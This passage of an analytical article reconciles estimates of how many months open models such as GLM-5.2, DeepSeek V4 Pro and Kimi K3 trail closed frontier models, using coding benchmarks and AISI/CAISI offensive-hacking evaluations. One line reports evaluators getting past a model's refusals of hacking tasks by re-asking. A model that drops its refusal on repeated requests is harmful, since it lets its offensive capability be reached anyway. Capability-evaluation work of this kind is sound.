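| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 16 April 2026 or later | 2.0 or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 |
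| CAISI's overall score | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 |
| AISI's simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 |

Most of the spread among the five lags comes from the tests. The choice of dates can't explain it, because all five run from one public release to another and end on the same day.

Z.ai's claim covers only standard coding benchmarks, and it holds up on at least one of them. The testing company vals.ai ran every model through the same agent software on Terminal-Bench 2.1. According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Opus 4.7 and about four points below Opus 4.8. CAISI found a much larger gap on PortBench, its private coding test. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Opus 4.6, which is older than either Opus model in Z.ai's claim, had scored 60% in May.

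The Artificial Analysis index adds subjects such as science and expert knowledge, and the lag goes from two months or less to 3.4.

AISI's two figures make the cleanest comparison because the same institute tested the same model on the same subject. The estimated lag is 2.4 months longer on long simulated attacks than on short tasks.

CAISI's estimate of 6.1 months is an average over subjects. On hacking alone, CAISI pairs GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, as AISI does on its short tasks, so the extra 1.8 months must come from the other subjects. Mathematics is an unlikely cause, since GLM-5.2 scored at least 95% on all three tests, about as well as the leading closed models. It also matched Opus 4.8 on the science test GPQA Diamond. But it trailed Opus 4.8 in software, by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified and 19 on PortBench. So CAISI and Z.ai seem to disagree most about coding, the only subject on which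 Z.ai made its claim.

A small difference in capability can change the estimated lag by months. The Artificial Analysis index pairs GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, while CAISI pairs it with GPT-5.2, which came out almost three months earlier. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.4 scores 156.1 and GPT-5.2 scores 153.7, which is within GPT-5.4's error range because that range extends down to 153.4.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, from two months to over eight

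The spread is wider for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out on 24 April 2026.

| Basis | Closed model it matched | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI interpreted them | GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | 5 March and 5 February 2026 | 1.6 to 2.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 2.2 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 5.0 |
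| AISI's simulated attacks | None, but it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | More than 6.8 |
| CAISI's overall score | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 8.5 |

The two shortest lags aren't independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and a version of Terminal-Bench, and DeepSeek reported results on all three. Measuring hacking instead more than doubles the lag, and measuring long attacks adds about two months more. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't a frontier model at hacking when it came out, so the lag behind the frontier on long attacks is longer than 6.8 months, though nobody has said by how much.

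CAISI's estimate of 8.5 months comes from a suite in which hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench carry about half the weight. Random error in the scores is too small to explain the difference between this estimate and one of two months. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4 Pro on CAISI's scale. If V4 Pro is level with GPT-5, which came out 8.5 months before GPT-5.5, the American frontier gained about 54 points a month over that period. The margin of error on V4 Pro's score is 28 points, or roughly two weeks of progress at that rate.

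The shortest and longest lag estimates also imply different rankings of Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro. yaroslavvb dates an open model by the earliest closed model that scores at least as high, which for V4 Pro was Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out twelve days before Sonnet 4.6, so if the tracker includes it, it must have scored lower than V4 Pro. CAISI found the reverse, estimating that Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a task. Changing the dates or the matching rule would not reconcile these two results.

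### The estimates for hacking

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the best open model at hacking when it came out. Its short tasks cover single skills such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacking websites. To allow comparison with older results, it used 70 of its 96 tasks:

- 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience
- 25 for apprentices, with one to three years of experience
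- 19 for practitioners, with three to ten years
- 8 for experts, with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out on the same day. AISI then ran all 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and each open model still matched the same closed models.

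That check is valuable because the token limit can greatly change results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that used 291 hacking tasks and ten professional security experts. With a limit of two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% success rate on tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. With ten million, it had the same success rate on tasks that take 10.5 hours. Lyptus Research found that this task length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so raising the limit had the same effect as about ten months of progress. An evaluator who raised the limit for only the open or only the closed model could create or erase a lag longer than most in the table.

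Lyptus Research also estimated that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed models. That equals the doubling time for task length, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

AISI's simulated attacks test whether a model can carry out a whole operation. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 but then stalled, and its overall result was level with Opus 4.5's. Results on AISI's other simulated networks were broadly similar.

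AISI regards these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The networks have no active defenders, so completing an attack on one doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

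AISI probably slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of them. Refusals had little effect on the results, since V4 Pro only sometimes declined a short task and AISI got around this by asking again. The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, a simulated attack that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Comparing models at equal cost would therefore shorten the measured lag.

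According to AISI, open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed models. That range comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't check which models and tasks produced it. If it covers only short tasks, the comparable figures for 2026 are 4.3 and 5.0 months, and the lag fell by more than the headline suggests. If it also covers simulated attacks, the comparable range is 4 to 7 months, which overlaps with the earlier one.

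Epoch AI's lag for hacking, six to seven months, looks longer than the 4.3 months that AISI and CAISI found for GLM-5.2. The main reason is that Epoch AI counts back from the date of its estimate, not from the date the model was announced. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3 a Cyber ECI score of 160, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162). Those models came out in March and April, six to seven months before the estimate. Z.ai had already announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), and counting from that date would give a shorter lag.

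| End date | Lag behind GPT-5.4 | Lag behind GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3's announcement, 14 August | 5.3 months | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI's estimate, 16 October | 7.4 months | 5.8 months |

GLM-5.3 was about four to five months behind when it was announced, much like GLM-5.2. Z.ai planned to publish the weights two weeks later, and using that date would add half a month to the lag. The later date is the right one for measuring how far behind open models were in October. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

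### How close Kimi K3 came

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 prompted the strongest claim that the lag had disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that the model had caught up with systems that defined the American frontier weeks earlier. The article's evidence came largely from Arena, where people vote on models' answers. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). It also ranked above Opus 4.8 for text in general.

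A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability and found it significantly below that of the most recent frontier models.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Runs completed, out of 10 | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| Chrome flaws that it used to run code of its choice, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

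Kimi K3 was a clear advance on GLM-5.2. Completing even one run means it can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone gives it access. Four publicly released closed models had already done this. The institutes gave no lag in months, and converting the steps into months would require the results and release dates of closed models that also stopped near step 17.

Both findings can be true, because they concern different tasks. But voters' preference for Kimi K3's web pages is poor evidence about the overall American lead. Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to popular benchmarks and made it somewhat worse at other tasks as a result. Cloutier and colleagues note that Kimi K3 may beat Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it.

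### Why Epoch AI's figure fell from a year to three months

Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year in November 2024 and at 3.5 months in October 2025, although the second estimate also covers 2023 and 2024. Epoch's switch from separate benchmarks to a single index explains little of the difference on its own, because GPT-4's lag is about 16 months by either method. The lenient rule for ties shortens that lag only to 14 months.

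The rule for ties made a much bigger difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lag, because Llama 3.1 405B counted as a match under it after only 33 days. DeepSeek-V3 passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in December 2024, so if ties didn't count, the lag could have been as long as six months instead of one.

The error bars on early models don't seem unusually wide. If they were, they would produce more ties of this kind. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, the error bar spans 12 points for the first version of GPT-4, but less than 8 for Llama 2 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, it spans 10 to 11 points. The October 2025 estimate may have used different error bars.

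The pace of the frontier changed too. Epoch AI's October scores rise by 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an open model 4 points behind the frontier in mid-2024 was more than a year behind. Since September 2024 the frontier has gained 14 points a year, according to a later Epoch AI analysis. At that pace, a 4-point gap is a lag of about three and a half months. The 2024 report came out soon after a slow period for closed models, whereas the 2025 average includes a year of much faster progress.

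Leaving out the levels that open models hadn't reached also lowered the 2025 average. The best open model with a score had 139.6 points and GPT-5 had 150.0, so at face value the average excluded the top ten points of the closed frontier. OpenAI's o1 had been out for more than ten months, and no open model in that table had beaten its score of 140.6.

The faster frontier and the rule for ties are therefore the most likely explanations for the drop, with the missing levels adding to their effect. The lag may also have shortened, but comparing the two headline figures can't show by how much.

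### Why GPT-3.5's lag is almost 20 months

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide the history of language models into three eras and ask how long open models took to match each era's first leading closed model. They count GPT-3.5 Turbo as matched only when Llama 3.1 405B came out on 23 July 2024, 19.7 months after ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5 on 30 November 2022.

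Cloutier and colleagues averaged scores on four tests, so an open model didn't have to win on every one. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). Each test was scaled so that the era's best result was 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7, Llama 2 70B 39.9 and Llama 3.1 405B 86.

Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by ten points, so a weaker open model might have matched GPT-3.5 Turbo sooner. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released on 7 June 2024, also beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on Epoch AI's October 2025 scores. Using Qwen2-72B instead would shorten the lag by only six weeks.

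Which version of GPT-3.5 was tested matters far more. OpenAI updated the model several times, and Epoch AI's score is for the version of 6 November 2023. If Cloutier and colleagues tested that version too, the lag from its release to that of Llama 3.1 405B is 8.5 months. The 19.7-month estimate would then combine the launch date of one version with the score of another, as with o3's preview.

Their main claim is that the lag halves with each era, from 19.7 months for GPT-3.5 to 8.5 for o1 and 4.8 for Opus 4.5. The o1 figure may have the same problem. It runs from the release of o1-preview in September 2024 to the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, because the January version was still 12 points short of o1's score. But the January version had easily beaten o1-preview on the AIME mathematics exam, so a 12-point deficit makes more sense if the score belongs to the full version of o1, which OpenAI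 released on 17 December 2024. Measured from that date, the lag is 5.3 months.

The third figure depends on which model marks the start of the era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable, and Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months. If they had chosen GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their tests, the figure would have been six months, the time GLM-5.2 took to pass it.

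Measuring from the last closed model of the first era, rather than the first, also changes the trend. DeepSeek-V3 reportedly matched GPT-4o after about seven and a half months, with an average of 94.1 against 95.5. The lags are then 7.5, 8.5 and 4.8 to 6 months, which still suggests some narrowing, but not a regular halving.

### Whether the lag is shrinking or growing

AISI, Cloutier and colleagues, Mozilla and yaroslavvb all report that open models are catching up. *How far behind are open models?* reports that the lag has grown since January 2025, and Epoch AI found a slightly longer lag in early 2026 than before. Doubleword found a lag of just under five months, with no change on average.

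Some of these claims differ only in where they start. The widest gap on yaroslavvb's chart is for DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds the narrowest gap around DeepSeek R1, released 25 days later. The lag therefore appears to shrink when measured from DeepSeek-V3 but grow when measured from R1. The later start is safer, because the 9.8-month lag for DeepSeek-V3 comes from an index that ranks older models poorly.

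Much of the dispute between Cloutier and colleagues and *How far behind are open models?* also depends on whether R1 matched o1-preview in January 2025. The answer varies by test, because R1 beat o1-preview in mathematics but not in science. If R1 did match it, the lag was 4.3 months, and a lag of five or six months in 2026 is an increase. If open models didn't catch up until May 2025, the lag was 8.5 months and has fallen since.

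Open models can also gain ground in one subject while losing it in others. Doubleword's flat average hides a steep fall in the coding lag, while most of the other lags grew moderately. The tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for 2026 focus on agents that write code, search the web and do office work, so they would find narrowing even if open models were falling behind in other subjects. AISI's finding about hacking is likewise compatible with a growing lag on the private tests in *How far behind are open models?*

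The two models from the start of this comparison, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, show how the direction can depend on the measure even over two months. GLM-5.2 came out 53 days after V4 Pro. On the Artificial Analysis index, it matched a closed model only 16 days newer than the one V4 Pro had matched, so the lag grew from 2.2 to 3.4 months. On CAISI's overall score, the closed model was 126 days newer and the lag fell from 8.5 to 6.1 months. (CAISI had changed some of its tests in between, which may account for part of the fall.)

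An earlier dispute about o1 has a similar cause. About 11 months after o1-preview came out, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML to argue that open models still hadn't caught up with o1's advance, and that models such as Qwen3 had only matched DeepSeek's. But on Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, the July 2025 version of Qwen3 had already passed o1, about seven months after the full version of o1 came out.

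Mozilla's trend is the most optimistic about open models. It found that the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would draw level in about eleven months:

- Closed models are ahead by 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 doublings.
- Open models gain 1 ÷ 3.9 − 1 ÷ 5.5 = 0.075 doublings a month.
- 0.8 ÷ 0.075 is about 11 months.

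That date is too uncertain for most people to plan around because it assumes that two fitted rates will hold for almost a year. Closed developers have also kept setting records since it was projected. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on the ECI, up from the previous month's best of 169.

A lag can also be short in months while the gap in score is wide. In October, GLM-5.3 matched the spring's best closed models at hacking, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 11 points higher than it on the Cyber ECI.

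### Which disagreements remain

Several of the disagreements disappear when the definitions match. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for hacking is consistent with the four months from AISI and CAISI when all three measure to the open model's release. The drop in the lag from a year in 2024 to 3.5 months in 2025 mostly reflects how fast the frontier moved and how ties were treated. The 19.7-month lag for GPT-3.5 may be less than half as long if the start date must be that of the version tested.

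Estimates of the lag in coding still disagree. GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but well behind the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 towards Terminal-Bench, which is public, or PortBench could test something that GLM-5.2 is bad at for other reasons. Outsiders can't tell which while CAISI keeps PortBench private.

Whether V4 Pro or Opus 4.6 is the more capable model depends on how much weight to give hacking, abstract reasoning and unfamiliar coding tasks, and people with different uses for a model can reasonably choose different weights. Until they agree on the weights, V4 Pro will have two correctly calculated lags, one of about two months and another of more than eight.

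It is also unclear whether the lag has grown or shrunk since January 2025. The evidence that it is shrinking is strongest in coding and hacking, and the evidence that it is growing is strongest on private tests of other skills. A study could test this by running the leading open and closed models from each quarter since R1 on the same set of private tests and reporting each subject separately, but none of the estimates in the table was made this way.
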